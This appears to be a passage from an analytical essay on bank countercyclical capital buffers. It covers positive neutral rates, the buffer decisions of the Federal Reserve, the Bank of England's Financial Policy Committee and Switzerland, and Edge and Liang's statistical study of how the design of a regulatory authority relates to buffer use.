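A buffer rate of zero is a failure only if there was a credit boom to restrain. Many countries had no boom when the buffer was introduced because they were still recovering from the financial crisis, so counting them all as inactive makes regulators look more timid than they were.

Czechia, Hong Kong and Sweden did raise their buffers when credit was above trend and the guide gave a positive rate, although at times by less than the guide indicated. Bulgaria's latest increase belongs with these, because the authority cited sustained strong credit growth.

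It is hard to identify countries that failed to raise the buffer during a credit boom. Finland is the clearest candidate in Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer's survey, because it never announced a positive rate before the pandemic even though the guide gave one at some point. France and Germany were also below the guide at times, but they did raise the buffer, in 2018 and 2019. The authorities in all three countries pointed to other indicators, and they may have been right to do so, given how badly the credit gap has performed.

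The guide can also miss failures, because an inflated trend hides new booms. Credit growth is probably the better measure, and Edge and Liang's results using it suggest that authorities did tend to respond to booms. But authorities could still have failed in many individual cases, and Edge and Liang do not judge whether any particular decision was right.

Even an authority that raised the buffer during a boom may have acted too late. The pandemic hit before the booms of the 2010s had run their course, so nobody learned how well the buffers would have worked in a bust. The increases may also have been too small. The Basel Committee cites a Bank of England analysis, which found that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5–5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. No authority has yet set a rate above 2.5%. Where banks already held surplus capital, a higher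 rate may not have led them to add any.

It is also unclear how much independence from government contributed to buffer increases. Norway was the first country to raise the buffer, and its finance ministry made the decision. In Denmark, the government decides. Both countries have used the buffer without giving an independent body the final say, but their ministers took advice from expert bodies and might not have acted without it.

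### From a decision to a standing requirement

The positive neutral rate is the main reform to come out of this record. The United Kingdom announced the first one in 2016, and Czechia and Lithuania also adopted the approach before the pandemic. Most others followed after 2020, when countries with a buffer of zero had nothing to release. Sweden's regulator judged that cutting its buffer had helped, and introduced a neutral rate of 2% in March 2021.

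By November 2024, the Basel Committee counted at least 17 jurisdictions that had a positive neutral rate or were introducing one, at levels from 0.5% to 2%. Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands, South Africa (where the rate was still a proposal), Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom were Committee members. The other ten were Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovenia. The European Systemic Risk Board also counts 17 countries in its area, but its list includes Denmark and Norway, which build up the buffer early without a fixed neutral level.

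Authorities say they made the change because some shocks have nothing to do with credit and a regulator may not recognise a boom in time, so it helps to have a buffer in place already. The Basel Committee's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* (2022) adds that banks may be reluctant to use other buffers. If one bank uses its conservation buffer, investors may take it as a sign of weakness. When the authority lowers the countercyclical requirement for every bank at once, no single bank stands out. The Committee supports neutral rates as a voluntary choice but notes that some authorities do not think such rates suit their countries.

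Regulators have no agreed way to choose the buffer's level. The Dutch central bank set its 2% rate in proportion to Dutch banks' peak losses in past crises, which came to €12 billion between 2007 and 2016. It also wanted a buffer large enough to release in stages. One ECB model bases the buffer on how much harm shocks do at different levels of risk. It gives a neutral rate of about 1.3% for the euro area if the maximum is 2.5%.

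Once the reform puts a neutral rate of 2% in force, a regulator that does nothing leaves the buffer at 2%, instead of at zero as under the original design. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets in the country then has to hold another $2 billion of capital even if the regulator never notices the boom, so regulators' bias toward inaction helps keep banks resilient. Hong Kong changed its law in 2023 to allow a positive neutral rate, because the old rules allowed a positive rate only when credit growth was excessive.

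A neutral rate does much less to restrain a boom, because a constant requirement does not become stricter as the boom grows. Regulators must still decide to go above the neutral level, and they have the usual reasons to delay. The ESRB (2025), in a joint report with the ECB, found that authorities with neutral rates did not expect them to lead to higher requirements at the peak of the cycle. If the peak would be 2.5% either way, a neutral rate of 1% makes banks hold some of the capital earlier and leaves the regulator only 1.5 points to add during the boom.

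One objection is that a buffer that applies in ordinary times is just a higher permanent requirement. This is partly true. The Basel Committee found that most jurisdictions did not reduce other requirements when they introduced a neutral rate, so banks there faced a higher total. Banks also worry about other requirements that outlast their original purpose. Eurofi (2026), a forum for financial firms and regulators, reports a complaint at its March seminar that the reasons for keeping certain buffers and floors were unclear. A regulator replied that some countries still had unresolved risks in commercial property.

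Supporters reply that the authority can release a neutral buffer when banks need it, unlike a permanent requirement. Suppose one country has a fixed requirement of 10.5%, and another has a fixed requirement of 8.5% plus a neutral buffer of 2%. Banks in both countries need 10.5% in ordinary times, but the second country can lower its requirement to 8.5% overnight in a crisis. The RBA argues that a country can swap part of its fixed requirement for a neutral buffer without raising its average requirement. The Netherlands and Estonia did something similar when they replaced their older systemic risk buffers with neutral rates.

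The reply depends on the authority releasing the buffer at the right time. In a 2019 memo for New Zealand's central bank, *Setting the Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, Prior (2022) recommended making 1.5 percentage points of a proposed 16% capital requirement releasable. Colleagues who reviewed the plan objected that it relied on the central bank knowing when a crisis had begun and whether it had ended. If the central bank released the buffer too early, the largest banks could face a second shock with a requirement of only 14.5%. Prior also considered whether the buffer might invite political interference, because the central bank had to consult the finance minister before raising it.

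Politics can also make it hard to restore the buffer. Banks and borrowers welcome a release, and will probably resist a later increase as they did the first. Some authorities have tried to plan the rebuilding in advance. The Dutch central bank plans, in principle, to rebuild its buffer by one percentage point a year, and Poland's committee intends to wait at least two years after a release before rebuilding. Hong Kong's monetary authority, after halving its rate in 2024, said it would consider a gradual increase only when growth was more broadly based and credit and property conditions warranted it.

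## Three case histories: the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland

A count of decisions shows which authorities acted, but finding out why requires looking at votes, minutes and speeches. The United States has kept its buffer at zero since creating it. The United Kingdom has announced six increases and two cuts. Switzerland, where the cabinet decides, has used a buffer that covers only home loans.

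### The United States: a high bar for acting

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform law after the crisis, Congress told bank regulators to "seek to make" capital requirements countercyclical but left the method to them. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, sets the buffer for the banks it supervises. It expects to decide jointly with the two other federal bank regulators. When the Board settled its policy in 2016, the buffer applied only to banks with more than $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposures.

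The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2016) sets out the Board's test for raising the buffer. In a December 2015 draft, the Board had said it would most likely act when risks across the financial system were "somewhat above normal". It received two comments. One commenter wanted it to wait until credit growth was excessive. The Board refused because it wanted to start early and raise the rate in small steps. But it replaced "somewhat" with "meaningfully" and called this a clarification. Under its definition, vulnerabilities are meaningfully above normal if they are already large enough to cause material unexpected losses when something goes wrong, or if the Board expects them to become so. The change is the clearest sign in the American record that outside comment affected the buffer, but a change of one word is weak evidence of capture.

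The commenters raised several other objections that came up again in later years. They argued that bubbles tend to form in particular sectors, so a capital requirement on all lending is a poor remedy. They also said that the largest banks supply only a small part of American credit and already had enough capital to withstand a bad recession, and that a higher requirement might push lending towards less regulated firms. The Board answered that it would consider each time whether the buffer was the best tool available, and would watch for lending that moved elsewhere.

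The procedure also favours a zero rate. To raise the rate, the Board expects to publish its reasons, invite comments for at least 30 days and then usually give banks 12 months' notice, whereas a cut can take effect the day after the decision. Twelve months after an increase takes effect, the rate returns to zero unless the Board decides to keep or change it.

The Board's announcements explain little of its reasoning. The Federal Reserve reported its October 2016 vote for a zero buffer in three short paragraphs, and repeated them almost word for word in later announcements (Federal Reserve 2019, 2020). Each says that the Board followed its framework, but none gives a figure or an assessment of the risks. Individual members made their arguments in speeches.

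### The vote of March 2019

Lael Brainard, a member of the Board, argued for raising the buffer. In *Assessing Financial Stability over the Cycle* (Brainard 2018), she was worried mainly about corporate debt. Business borrowing was close to its historical peak relative to GDP, and the firms whose debts had grown most over the previous year already had high debt and low earnings. Leveraged loans, which go to such firms, had grown by about 12% in a year to around $1 trillion. Roughly 80% of them had few of the usual protections for lenders, compared with less than 30% a decade earlier.

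Brainard argued that markets will not build buffers in good times, because confidence is greatest when risk is highest, and that an independent regulator should act as a "counterweight". She thought a modest buffer would cost banks little, because they were very profitable and could meet it by keeping the capital they had or paying out slightly less to shareholders.

The Board's other members were not persuaded. In October 2018, RegReport's *With financial stability risks moderate, regulator sees no reason to invoke* (2018) quoted Randal Quarles, the Board's vice chair for supervision, as calling financial stability risks "moderate". On 5 March 2019, the Board voted four to one to keep the buffer at zero. The Federal Reserve's *Board Votes 2019* (2019) lists Jerome Powell, Richard Clarida, Quarles and Michelle Bowman in favour and Brainard against.

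Quarles (2019), in *Frameworks for the Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, defended the decision later that month. He accepted much of Brainard's evidence. Business debt was historically high, the riskiest kinds had grown most, and there were signs of weaker lending standards. But households had cut their debts relative to GDP, banks had far more capital than before the crisis, and they depended much less on short-term funding that lenders can withdraw suddenly. Overall, he judged that vulnerabilities were within their normal range.

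Quarles and Brainard therefore disagreed more about how to weigh the risks than about the facts. Quarles let low risks in households and banks offset high risks in companies. Brainard thought the corporate risks were enough to justify a buffer, because excesses in one market can deepen a recession. The Board's 2016 policy supports both approaches, because it says the decision should reflect overall vulnerabilities "as well as any concerns related to one or more classes" of them.

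They also disagreed about how much corporate losses would hurt the banks. Quarles said that banks had limited direct exposure to the riskiest borrowers and, as far as anyone could measure, limited indirect exposure. Brainard pointed to about $90 billion that banks had invested in bundles of leveraged loans, and to their growing credit lines to other financial firms. Banks could also be left holding loans they had arranged and planned to sell if buyers disappeared.

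The broadest argument for keeping the buffer at zero was that other rules already served its purpose. Every year the Federal Reserve runs stress tests, which estimate each large bank's losses in a hypothetical severe recession and check that enough capital would remain. Quarles noted that in the 2018 tests the largest banks would have come out of such a recession with more capital than large banks had before the 2008 crisis. With standing requirements this high, he presumed that the buffer would be zero "most of the time". The ABA Banking Journal's *Quarles Defends Fed Decision to Hold Capital Buffer at Zero* (2019) reports that its publisher, the American Bankers Association, had also opposed an increase, arguing in comment letters that stress tests already made capital requirements countercyclical.

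Quarles's argument holds for the level of capital, but it does not show that the requirements were countercyclical. Brainard observed that the stress tests had used increasingly severe recession scenarios in recent years but had generally projected smaller falls in capital. Actual capital ratios at the largest banks had been flat or had fallen slightly. Quarles conceded that the American approach would often leave regulators with no buffer to cut if conditions suddenly worsened.

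The credit-to-GDP gap supported the majority, but only weakly. American credit was below its estimated trend at the time of the 2016 and 2019 votes, so the Basel guide gave a buffer of zero. But the boom before 2008 had inflated the trend, as it had in Britain. The ratio also combines household and business debt, so the fall in household debt concealed the rise in business debt. Quarles mentioned the gap as one of several indicators and did not base his argument on it.

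Brainard said the 2016 framework implied a positive buffer about a third of the time, when vulnerabilities were in the top third of their historical range. That is consistent with Quarles's "most of the time", since the buffer would still usually be zero. If each year were an independent draw, the chance of nine zeros in a row would be about 2.6%. Vulnerabilities change slowly, so the true chance is much higher, and low vulnerabilities could still justify a long run of zeros. But the run becomes harder to defend as the years pass and the Board's own reports describe high asset prices and heavy corporate debt.

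Some evidence suggests that members' general views on regulation mattered too. Besides the buffer vote, Brainard voted against the majority eight times in 2019, mostly on relaxing or simplifying rules for large banks. President Trump had appointed all four members of the majority to the posts they held, and President Obama had appointed Brainard. But party cannot be the whole explanation, because Obama's appointees had also kept the buffer at zero in 2015 and 2016.

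Some members also feared that raising the buffer would cause a downturn, according to American Banker's *Fed votes against deploying big-bank capital buffer*. Powell had said in December that he was "absolutely willing" to use the buffer once conditions met the test. This is consistent with inaction bias, but also with a reasonable judgment that the test had not yet been met.

Even if the Board had voted in March 2019 to raise the buffer, the increase might not have helped much in the pandemic. With the usual 12 months' notice, it would have taken effect in March 2020, just as the pandemic arrived, and a comment period could have delayed it further. Banks would have spent the year building up capital, which has some value, but the Board would have had little or no buffer in force to release.

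By the end of 2019, the two sides had moved closer. In RegReport's *Brainard presses use of countercyclical buffer to ‘temper’ financial cycle* (2019), Brainard calls active use of such tools "vital" because it would leave interest rates free to deal with jobs and inflation. Quarles saw "real merit" in exploring a British-style buffer of 1% in normal times. Banking Dive reported that he wanted either to raise the buffer's baseline or to increase the capital that banks must hold after stress tests, in place of two other requirements the Federal Reserve had proposed in 2018. The Board's leading supporter and leading opponent of an increase had both found reasons to want a positive rate, so their diagnosis of the risks cannot by itself explain why the rate stayed at zero.

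### Nearly five years without a vote

The Board affirmed the buffer at zero again on 18 December 2020. On 7 August 2025, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Lisa Cook, who chaired the Board's financial stability committee. Warren complained that the Board had not voted on the buffer since December 2020 and asked Cook to recommend a vote to activate it (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

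Warren accused the Board of violating its own policy of annual review. In that policy, the Board says only that it "expects to consider at least once per year" what the rate should be, and does not commit to a vote. Members may have considered the matter each year and seen no reason to change the rate. But outsiders had no way of knowing whether they had, and without a vote they lost the only regular occasion when each member had to take a public position.

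Her case for raising the buffer drew largely on the Federal Reserve's own stability report of April 2025. Share and property prices were high, and hedge funds' borrowing was at or near its highest level since 2013. She added, from other sources, that investors were demanding very little extra interest on risky corporate debt, and that bank lending to private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system, had grown by 145% in five years. She also objected that the Board was voting to reduce large banks' capital instead of increasing it.

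Warren also argued in her letter that a recession was increasingly likely, citing weak job growth and the effects of tariffs, which complicates her case for raising the buffer. If the Board had approved an increase in the autumn of 2025 with the usual notice, it would have applied from late 2026, and a recession before then would have forced the Board to cancel it. An economics professor quoted in Central Banking's *Warren's buffer plea is point-scoring, says expert* thought she was trying to score partisan points, although he shared her concern about weak lenders.

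The letter shows that political pressure can also push towards tightening. But Warren belonged to the minority party and could not compel the Board to act, while the banks' objections supported the course the Board was already taking. Even so, the 2016 framework is a more likely explanation for the outcome than the banks' lobbying. It treated zero as the normal rate, required a strong case for anything higher, and let the buffer lapse if nobody acted. Within that framework, the 2019 diagnosis was defensible but open to dispute. The Board published no vote or explanation for the years after 2020, so its diagnosis for that period cannot be judged.

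### The United Kingdom: a buffer for ordinary times

In the United Kingdom, the power belongs to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which has had statutory powers since April 2013. The Governor chairs it, and the voting members include other senior Bank officials and outside experts. A Treasury official attends but cannot vote.

Parliament has given the committee two objectives. Its first is to help the Bank protect financial stability, mainly by identifying and reducing risks to the system as a whole. Subject to that, it must support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, also sends the committee recommendations, which it must answer but need not follow. The law requires the committee to set the buffer every quarter and to take the Basel guide into account.

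| Decision | New rate | Due to apply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 0.5% | March 2017 | Cancelled before it applied |
| July 2016 | 0% | At once | Held for about a year |
| June 2017 | 0.5% | June 2018 | Took effect |
| November 2017 | 1% | November 2018 | Took effect |
| December 2019 | 2% | December 2020 | Cancelled before it applied |
| March 2020 | 0% | At once | Held until December 2021 |
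| December 2021 | 1% | December 2022 | Took effect |
| July 2022 | 2% | July 2023 | Took effect |

The committee published its strategy in December 2015, saying it expected to set a rate of about 1% when risks were at a "standard" level, meaning neither subdued nor elevated. This positive neutral rate explains most of the decisions that followed.

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee Meeting 23 March 2016* (2016) describes the first increase in the UK buffer. The committee judged that risks from domestic credit were no longer subdued, as they had been just after the crisis, but were not yet elevated. Total credit to households and companies had grown by only 2.1% in a year, although lending to landlords had risen by 11.5% and consumer credit by 9%. The Basel guide implied a buffer of zero. Credit would have had to grow by about 9% a year for three years just to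 close the credit-to-GDP gap on which the guide is based, returning debt to its pre-crisis level relative to GDP. Most members therefore thought the guide might be unreliable, and the committee set it aside.

Members disagreed about how large the increase should be. Some wanted 0.75%, because an increase takes effect only after a year and the committee would need a worthwhile amount of capital to release in a bad year. A majority preferred 0.5%, because the recovery in credit was uncertain, a tax change was about to slow lending to landlords, and Britain would vote in June on whether to leave the European Union. The law requires the chair to seek consensus where possible, and the minority accepted 0.5% on condition that the committee described it as a step towards 1%.

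Few banks needed to raise capital to meet the new buffer. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises individual banks, had agreed to cut its own bank-by-bank buffers by up to 0.5% when the new one took effect, since both covered some of the same risks. Banks with about three-quarters of outstanding British lending would therefore see no increase in their total buffers. For most of the banking system, the committee was replacing buffers it could not release with one it could. Total buffers would rise for the other banks, including many smaller ones that had supplied about half of the recent growth in lending, but almost all of them already had enough capital.

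The increase never took effect. Britain voted to leave the EU on 23 June 2016, and on 1 July the committee cut the rate to zero, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee Meetings* (2016). In the week after the vote, the pound fell by 9% against a basket of currencies and British bank shares fell by 20% on average. The committee wanted to act before losses appeared, so that banks would not respond to the uncertainty by hoarding capital and restricting loans. It said it expected to keep the rate at zero until at least June 2017.

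Although the requirement it cancelled had not yet taken effect, the committee freed capital immediately by asking the supervisor to make its promised cut in the bank-by-bank buffers without waiting for the new buffer to replace them. Requirements fell by £5.7 billion, which the committee said could support up to £150 billion of lending. That is about £26 of loans for every pound of capital, so it assumes loans with low risk weights, such as mortgages. At a risk weight of 100% and a capital requirement of 8%, the same sum would support about £71 billion. The committee worried mainly that banks would pay the money out to shareholders instead, and the supervisor told them not to use the cut to raise dividends.

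A year later, the committee started again. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee Meeting on 21 June 2017* (2017), domestic risks were back at a standard level. Bank lending had grown by 7.3% over two years, almost exactly in line with the economy, and the credit gap was still well below zero. Consumer credit was the exception. It had grown by 10.3% in a year, and the committee responded partly by speeding up a stress test of such loans.

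Some members wanted to go straight to 1%, which would require £11.4 billion of capital across the system. Most banks had kept the money set aside for the cancelled 0.5%, so for them the real increase would be half as large. Most members again preferred two steps. They thought a sudden move might make investors believe the committee was unusually worried. They also thought that if banks expected the buffer to return in large jumps after every cut, they would hold on to spare capital and a future release would do less good. The minority agreed once the committee said it expected to reach 1% in November, and the committee raised the buffer to 1% that month.

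Both times the committee split over the size of an increase, it chose the smaller one. This was a mild form of caution about tightening, and it slowed the buildup of the buffer. Banks did not have to meet a 1% buffer until nearly three years after the December 2015 strategy. In the four years between the first increase and the pandemic, a positive rate was in force for only about 20 months.

There is little sign that ministers caused the delay. The *Record of the Meeting Between the Governor of the Bank of England* (2017) describes a July meeting at which the Chancellor welcomed the committee's actions and its commitment to high standards, but stressed that the government wanted a "globally competitive financial system". A bank supervisor might read that phrase as a hint, but the committee raised the rate in November as planned. Official records are limited evidence of pressure because the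 people they describe also approve them. The law also allows the committee to withhold passages, and in 2016 it held back some text about planning for the referendum until July.

A later *Record of the meeting between the Governor of the Bank of England* and the Chancellor shows that the committee kept the rate at 1% in November 2018 and said it was ready to move in either direction. The *Record of Governor and Chancellor meeting on December 2019 FSR* reports that the committee next changed its strategy, raising its rate for a standard risk environment from about 1% to about 2%. Because it judged that risks were standard, the actual rate would also rise to 2% on 16 December 2020.

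One reason was that a large buffer is hard to build from a low start. UK Finance's *With greater additional CCyB resilience comes lower Pillar 2A add-ons* notes that one of the committee's outside members thought it would be hard to get from 1% to the 3.5–5% that banks would have needed before the 2008 crisis. UK Finance, which represents the banks, also described the supervisor's plan to lower other requirements in return. As in 2016, this offer probably did much to limit opposition.

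When the pandemic arrived, the buffer rate was still 1%. On 11 March 2020, the committee cut it to zero and cancelled the planned increase to 2%. LexBlog's *BoE record of the Financial Policy Committee June 2020* (2020) reports that the committee expected to keep the rate at zero until at least March 2021, and that the pace of any increase after that would depend on how much capital banks had lost and how easily they could rebuild it while still lending. In December 2020, the committee extended this period to at least the end of 2021, according to Law360's *BoE Eases Capital Requirements To Help Banks Lend* (2020).

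The committee then decided in December 2021 to raise the rate to 1%, and in July 2022 to raise it to 2%, each with a year's notice. By July 2022, energy prices had risen sharply and the economic outlook had worsened considerably, but the committee judged that banks were strong enough to absorb the increase. The 2% rate took effect in July 2023, more than three years after the release.

The Financial Policy Committee's assessment of risk explains the British decisions better than pressure does, but only together with the rule that the committee had adopted in advance. British and American officials reached much the same view of their financial systems in the late 2010s. The Federal Reserve found risks within their normal range, and the Financial Policy Committee found them at a standard level. The Basel guide was zero in both countries. The United States set its buffer at zero and the United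 Kingdom set its at 1% because the two authorities had already chosen different rates for ordinary conditions.

Britain's record is therefore good evidence that a committee will follow a published rule and build resilience in ordinary times. It is much weaker evidence that a committee will restrain a credit boom. The committee never set a rate above its standard level, so nobody knows whether it would have done so during a boom that voters and ministers were enjoying.

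### Switzerland: ministers and the mortgage boom

Of the three countries, only Switzerland raised its buffer because it had diagnosed a boom, and only there do elected politicians make the decision. The Swiss National Bank, the central bank, watches the market and consults FINMA, the bank supervisor. It then makes a formal proposal to the Federal Council, a cabinet of seven ministers, which can accept or reject the proposal. The rules allow a buffer on all lending or on one part of it, but the Swiss have applied it only to loans secured on homes in Switzerland.

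The central bank had reason to want such a tool because it could not raise interest rates to cool the housing market without also pushing up the franc. From September 2011 it was holding down the franc to protect exporters, which required interest rates close to zero. Cheap mortgages fed a long rise in house prices and household debt. A requirement aimed at mortgages offered a way to cool the housing market without strengthening the franc.

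In February 2013, before Norway announced its general buffer, the Swiss Federal Council accepted the central bank's proposal for a 1% buffer on home loans, which banks had to meet by the end of September. Mortgage lending and house prices kept growing faster than the central bank thought the economy justified, and in January 2014 the council doubled the rate to 2% from the end of June. Both times, banks had less than eight months to comply instead of the usual year.

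In 2013 the banks complained mainly that the buffer had come too soon. Their association had tightened its own lending rules in July 2012, requiring borrowers to provide at least 10% of a home's value from money outside their occupational pension and to pay the mortgage down to two-thirds of the home's value within 20 years. Bankers wanted time to see whether this worked before the government added a capital charge. The argument had some merit, since half a year is too short to judge a change in lending standards, but the government went ahead anyway.

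The buffer placed only a light burden on borrowers. Suppose a mortgage of 600,000 francs has a risk weight of 35%, so that it counts as 210,000 francs of risk-weighted assets. A 2% buffer requires 4,200 francs of capital. If shareholders expect a return six percentage points higher than the interest on the debt their capital replaces, the bank's extra cost is about 250 francs a year, or 0.04% of the loan. The rules on deposits and repayments affected buyers far more directly. Ministers were willing to make banks safer, but they left much of the job of limiting borrowers to the lenders, whose association wrote these rules and submitted them to FINMA for approval.

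In March 2020, the Federal Council removed the buffer at the central bank's request, to give banks more room to lend during the pandemic. House prices and mortgage debt kept rising, and in January 2022 the central bank proposed restoring the buffer at 2.5%, the maximum and half a percentage point higher than before. The council agreed, and the rate applied from the end of September. By then the central bank had begun raising interest rates to fight inflation, so both policies now tended to restrain credit.

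The timing fits decisions based on diagnosis much better than decisions made under pressure. The rate rose as housing risks grew, was removed in an emergency and returned at a higher level, and the banks' objections did not stop it. The council accepted all four of the central bank's proposals, but the decisions alone cannot show whether ministers deferred to the experts or the central bank proposed only what it knew they would accept.

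The Swiss cabinet is also unusual. Parliament elects its members for fixed four-year terms, the largest parties share the seats, and sitting ministers rarely lose them. They have less to fear from an unpopular decision than a government that might be voted out over house prices, so Switzerland is weak evidence that politicians in general would do the same. It does show that ministers with the final decision can still approve tightening, at least when an independent central bank must propose it and the cost to any one borrower is small.

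## Does the design of the authority predict tightening?

The Swiss cabinet approved every increase its central bank proposed, while the Federal Reserve's Board, which has far more protection from voters, has never raised its buffer. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this contrast to show who should hold the power. Edge and Liang compared 58 countries to see whether some kinds of authority were more likely than others to use the buffer in similar economic conditions. The figures below come from their January 2020 draft. The version published in 2022 looks at increases in the buffer instead of whether it was above zero, and reaches similar conclusions.

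### What makes a committee strong

By 2017, 47 of the 58 countries had a financial stability committee. Edge and Liang used cluster analysis, a statistical method, to group committees that were similar on four features: whether legislation created the committee, whether it has a designated chair, whether it votes, and whether it has usable tools. A tool could be direct control of an instrument such as the buffer, the power to make a regulator comply with a recommendation or explain its refusal, or a formal role in advising on the buffer.

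Only 13 committees have all four features, and just two of those, the British and the French, set the buffer themselves. Another eight have everything except tools. A further 13 have a legal basis and a chair but do not vote, and hardly any have tools. The weakest 13 are mostly informal arrangements between agencies. About half have a single chair, and few vote.

Finance ministries sit on 40 of the 47 committees and chair or co-chair 25. Edge and Liang (2019) concluded that governments had given little weight to whether the committees could act. Governments seemed to care more about political legitimacy, which a finance ministry could supply, and about not giving more power to central banks that were already strong.

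Edge and Liang count a formal role in advising on the buffer as a tool when they define a strong committee. This is a weakness because a country that intended to use its buffer had a reason to give its committee that role. Some committees may therefore look strong because their countries already planned to act.

### How the model works

Edge and Liang recorded whether each country's buffer was above zero in each year from 2015 to 2019. They had enough data for 54 countries, which gives 270 observations. They then used a logit model, which adds up a score for each country in each year and converts it into a probability:

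probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Fast credit growth in the previous two years, economic growth, inflation and a costly banking crisis in 2007–2008 all raise the score. The design of the authority can raise or lower it. The weights are those that best fit what countries did. Each country has its own starting score, because a raised buffer is usually still in place a year later.

A country with a score of zero has a 50% chance of using the buffer. Adding one point raises that chance to 73%, but the same increase raises a country that starts at 12% to only 27%. A given change in score therefore has the largest effect on countries whose chance is near 50%.

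The table shows the model's estimates with other conditions at their averages. In the right-hand column, credit growth is one standard deviation (about eight percentage points) higher in both of the previous years. Some rows give a range because Edge and Liang estimated the figure in more than one way.

| Design of the authority | Chance of using the buffer | Chance with faster credit growth |
|---|---|---|
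| Strongest committees | 21% | 50% |
| Strongest, two member agencies | 50% | 75% |
| Strongest, five member agencies | 12% | 19% |
| Weakest committees | 7% | 18% |
| Weakest, two member agencies | 18% | 47% |
| Weakest, five member agencies | 3% | 5% |
| No committee | 17% | 38% |
| Committee or finance ministry sets the rate, or committee formally advises | 45–50% | 59–73% |
| Central bank sets the rate or formally advises | 14–18% | 21–39% |
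| Separate bank regulator sets the rate | 13% | 20% |

Countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely to use the buffer as those with the weakest, but only slightly more likely than countries with no committee (21% against 17%). In the 11 countries without a committee, a single agency has the job, almost always the central bank. Compared with that arrangement, a strong committee seems to make a country slightly more likely to use the buffer, and a weak one seems to make it less likely.

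A committee's size mattered more than its strength. A strong committee with five member agencies was less likely to use the buffer than a single agency acting alone. Across all committees, having one makes use of the buffer less likely once it has about four members, and 29 of the 47 have at least that many. Edge and Liang attribute this to the difficulty of getting many agencies to agree. The result for size remained when they added a measure of financial market development to the model, and the measure itself had no significant effect. They added it to check whether large committees belong to countries with complex financial systems, where lending can move away from banks and a bank capital requirement does less good.

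Edge and Liang conclude that the small and strong committees look like a real attempt to hand a technical job to experts, and that most of the others look symbolic. They also argue that strong committees responded more to credit growth, because faster growth raises their probability of using the buffer by 29 points in the table, compared with 11 for weak committees. The evidence for this is weaker than those figures suggest. None of their regressions lets the weight on credit growth differ between strong and weak committees, so much of the gap comes from the shape of the probability curve, which is steeper near 50%. Faster credit growth multiplies the odds of use by about 3.8 for strong committees and 2.9 for weak ones.

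### Finance ministries and the buffer

Edge and Liang found that the chance of using the buffer was about 45–50% in countries where a committee or the finance ministry set it, or where a committee formally advised on it. That is roughly three times the chance in countries where the existing bank regulator decided, whether or not that regulator was part of the central bank. The usual case for insulation predicts the reverse, that a regulator will tighten more readily if ministers have no part in the decision.

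The same pattern appears in a simple count of the countries in their data that had working rules for the buffer:

| Who set the buffer | Countries | Had raised it by May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank | 34 | 6 |
| Separate bank regulator | 15 | 4 |
| Finance ministry or government | 4 | 2 |
| Financial stability committee | 2 | 2 |

Use of the buffer also varied with who chaired the committee. Finance ministries chaired the committee in eight of the 14 countries that had raised the buffer, and central banks in two. Ministries chaired or co-chaired 25 committees in all, and central banks 19, so the buffer had been raised in about 32% of cases under ministries and 11% under central banks. This comparison does not adjust for credit growth or any other factor.

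The finding is weaker evidence about politicians than it appears, because Edge and Liang put committees and finance ministries in one category. They did so because neither had set bank capital requirements before. But the British committee is part of the Bank of England and its Treasury member cannot vote, so Britain's use of the buffer is little evidence that ministers encourage tightening. The French committee is a better example, since the finance minister chairs it. A ministry or government decided on its own in only four countries, and two of them, Norway and Denmark, had used the buffer.

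Chance could easily produce a result like that. If the 14 users were scattered at random among the 55 countries, four or more would fall into the combined group of six about 3% of the time. If the two committees are excluded, two or more users would fall among the four ministries about 22% of the time. Switzerland would strengthen the case for ministers, but Edge and Liang do not list it as a user, presumably because its buffer covers only home loans.

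Still, even the weaker version poses a problem for the insulation argument. If political control were a serious obstacle to using the buffer, ministries should have used it less often than central banks did, and there is no sign of that in these figures.

### Why might ministries have acted more?

Edge and Liang's explanation is that setting the buffer was a new kind of decision. Bank supervisors are used to writing rules about individual banks, and most continued to think that way. A committee or ministry that had never set capital requirements had to build a process from scratch, with regular assessments of risk across the financial system and someone accountable for the result.

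They support this with evidence from a different requirement, the surcharge for banks whose failure would damage the whole financial system. International guidelines largely fix the surcharge, and regulators set it through their ordinary rule-writing, so there was no new process for a committee to shape. Among 52 countries, those with the strongest committees were no more likely than others to set a minimum surcharge of at least 1%. Countries with strong committees were also no more likely to phase in the capital conservation buffer early, as 18 countries did.

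The comparison fits the explanation but is a weak test of it. Of the 30 countries with a minimum surcharge of 1% or more, 25 had exactly 1%, so there was little variation for the design of the authority to explain. Countries with a committee of four or fewer agencies were more likely to set a high surcharge than countries with a single authority, although the committee's strength made no difference. The buffer was also new to central banks. Those in Czechia and Hong Kong raised it in 2015, while most others left it at zero, so authorities could act without experience in setting capital.

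A severe banking crisis could also explain both the design and the decisions. A country that had paid heavily to rescue its banks might create a strong committee and also be keen to use the buffer, without one causing the other. Countries with the strongest committees had spent an average of 6% of GDP on restructuring banks, against 3% for those with the weakest. Of the 14 countries that used the buffer, eight (57%) had suffered a banking crisis that began in 2007 or 2008, compared with 38% of the whole sample.

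Edge and Liang allowed for this by adding either the cost of the crisis or the peak share of bad loans to the model. Each measure mattered, but so did the design of the authority. They also estimated two equations together, one for having a strong committee and one for using the buffer. The effect of strong committees remained, but none of the country characteristics they tried significantly explained why some countries had strong committees, so this test does little to rule out a hidden common cause. National wealth and good government are unlikely to be that cause, because the countries with the weakest committees were also rich and had a strong rule of law.

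The most basic problem is that only 14 countries raised the buffer. They mostly kept it up once they had raised it, so the 270 observations contain far less information than 270 separate decisions would. When Edge and Liang used only the 2019 data, the effect of a strong committee was barely significant at the loosest conventional level. When they used the full data but left Britain and France out of the strong group, the effect narrowly missed that level. The result for committees and ministries that set the rate held up better in the 2019 data, but it depends on the same few countries.

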